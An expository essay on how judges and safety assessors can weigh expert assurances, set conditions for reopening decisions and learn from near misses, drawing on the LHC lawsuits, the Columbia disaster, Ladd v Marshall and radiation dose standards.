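Judges prefer to rely on numbers when they can get them. In 1997 opponents of NASA's Cassini space probe, which carried 32.8 kilograms of plutonium, asked a court in Hawaii to stop the launch. The judge refused, relying on calculated probabilities and costs. A court hearing a case against the Large Hadron Collider would have had no such figures from neutral experts.

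Johnson proposes that a judge in this position examine the assessors and the shape of their argument. The judge would ask how much a physicist's career would suffer for saying that the machine was dangerous, who chose the reviewers, and how many steps in the argument required somebody to choose an assumption or a set of data. Bias will not convince a person that 2 + 2 = 5, but it can affect a long argument at many points. In his earlier article, Johnson lists four things to look for: defective theory, faulty work, credulity or neglect, and bias.

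A judge could also follow a conclusion from one document to the next. In CERN's case, the wording got stronger at each stage. Giddings and Mangano wrote that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". CERN's safety group, relying on their paper, wrote of "no conceivable danger", and the committee that reviewed the group's report called it "proof".

Johnson's other proposal is to compare what experts say about their own project with what they say elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall called the risk of dangerous black holes at the collider "essentially nonexistent". Writing about the financial crisis, she warned that experts have conflicts of interest and that it is hard to judge the risk of a false assumption. A lawyer could usefully ask her about the difference, but it doesn't prove that she was inconsistent, because bankers had no evidence for their assumptions comparable to billions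 of years of cosmic-ray collisions.

A judge can use this kind of review to decide how far to trust an assurance of safety, but not to determine how dangerous the machine is. If she stopped every project whose only experts were involved in it, she would stop most research at the frontier of a small field. She could instead use her doubts to decide who should bear the burden of proof, or to order an outside review before the machine starts. Nobody had tried the method on the collider when Johnson proposed it, because none of the lawsuits had reached a ruling on the merits.

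### Closing a question so that it can be reopened

People who decide under uncertainty will sometimes be wrong, so they should make their mistakes easy to notice and correct. HSE reviews its decisions after a suitable interval, and plans each review in advance so that companies collect the data needed for it.

Before she signs, an assessor can also write down which findings would reopen the question. For the research reactor's shutdown system, she might list a control rod that takes more than 1.2 seconds to drop, any change to the program, and two sensors out of action at once. She should name the person who must report each finding and say what happens in the meantime, such as keeping the reactor shut down until somebody explains the slow rod. She should do this early because, after a slow drop, the people who approved the system will have a motive to decide that 1.3 seconds was always acceptable.

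She can limit the damage from a wrong decision by starting small. The reactor might run at a tenth of its power for a year, which would expose people to less harm while the operators gain confidence. This works only if the harm would show up during the trial and the operators could still undo it. A year's trial would not reveal a cancer that takes twenty years to develop, and a cautious first week would not protect against an accelerator that could destroy the Earth in one collision.

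Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. Suppose that the rods have failed to drop three times in 30 years, and that each time a backup system stopped the reactor. If the backup fails 1 time in 100, independently of the rods, the yearly chance of an accident is about

$$\frac{3}{30} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

Somebody who counted only accidents would find none in 30 years. But the estimate depends on workers reporting every failure, and reports may fall only because workers have learned that reporting gets them into trouble.

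### Why courts make judgments final

Courts have long closed questions that they might have answered wrongly. Robert Jackson, a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in 1953 that the court was infallible only because it was final. Once a court has given final judgment and the time for appeal has passed, the losing party generally cannot sue the same opponent again over the same claim. A family that wins a dispute over its house can then sell it or build on it. Without finality, a rich litigant could keep suing until a poorer one gave up. A later trial would not necessarily be more accurate either, since witnesses forget and documents disappear.

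New evidence can still reopen a case under strict conditions. In England, the usual test for hearing new evidence in a civil appeal comes from *Ladd v Marshall* (1954):

1. The party could not have obtained the evidence for the trial with reasonable diligence.
2. It would probably have an important influence on the result.
3. It is apparently credible.

In that case, a witness testified at trial that she did not remember a disputed payment, and later offered to testify that she had lied and did remember it. The court refused to hear her because it did not consider a confessed liar credible enough. American federal courts have a similar rule for evidence that turns up after a civil judgment, and usually allow a party no more than a year to bring it.

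The conditions for reopening a decision are looser where a mistake would do more harm. In England, a public commission can send a criminal conviction back to the Court of Appeal many years later, but prosecutors can retry somebody after an acquittal only if the crime is serious and they have new and compelling evidence.

An assessor can borrow the second and third conditions from *Ladd v Marshall*, which keep out trivial and unreliable objections, but she should not borrow the first. A court can fairly hold a litigant responsible for carelessly missing evidence, but a cracked pipe is just as dangerous if an inspector should have found it last year. A safety decision should also have no deadline for new evidence, because an approved reactor goes on exposing people to risk every day, whereas a judgment mostly settles a past dispute.

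### A warning explained away

The Space Shuttle's design requirements did not allow debris to hit the orbiter, the part that carried the crew, but foam from the fuel tank hit it repeatedly. Investigators later found that foam had come off in more than 80 percent of the 79 missions for which they had usable pictures. Because the orbiters kept returning safely, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece struck one of the booster rockets, and the next launches went ahead before engineers had finished studying it. In January 2003 foam hit Columbia's left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

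Most anomalies are harmless, and a manager can't ground the fleet for every one, but an event that the safety argument rules out should reopen the argument even if nobody is hurt. After such an event, the argument no longer describes the system that is flying. The first foam strike already met this standard because it broke an assumption the design relied on.

### A question reopened without new evidence

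Britain's nuclear regulator lowered its target doses in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, though it acknowledged that estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. The taskforce regards this as tightening a standard for no real gain in safety. The lower doses elsewhere partly justify the change, since they are evidence of what companies can reasonably achieve, but they give no reason to think the old doses were more harmful than people had thought.

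In the United States, the pressure went the other way when an executive order of May 2025 directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which the commission had upheld after a review from 2015 to 2021. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the commission kept the model because little new scientific evidence had appeared since that review. A less independent regulator might have read the order as an instruction to reach a different conclusion.

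A government may legitimately change its mind, without a new experiment, about how much risk to accept in return for cheaper or cleaner power. It should then change the limit openly and leave the estimate of harm unchanged. An assessor asked to reopen a question can ask which finding has changed. If none has, but people's tolerance for the risk has, she can still report that to whoever sets the limits.
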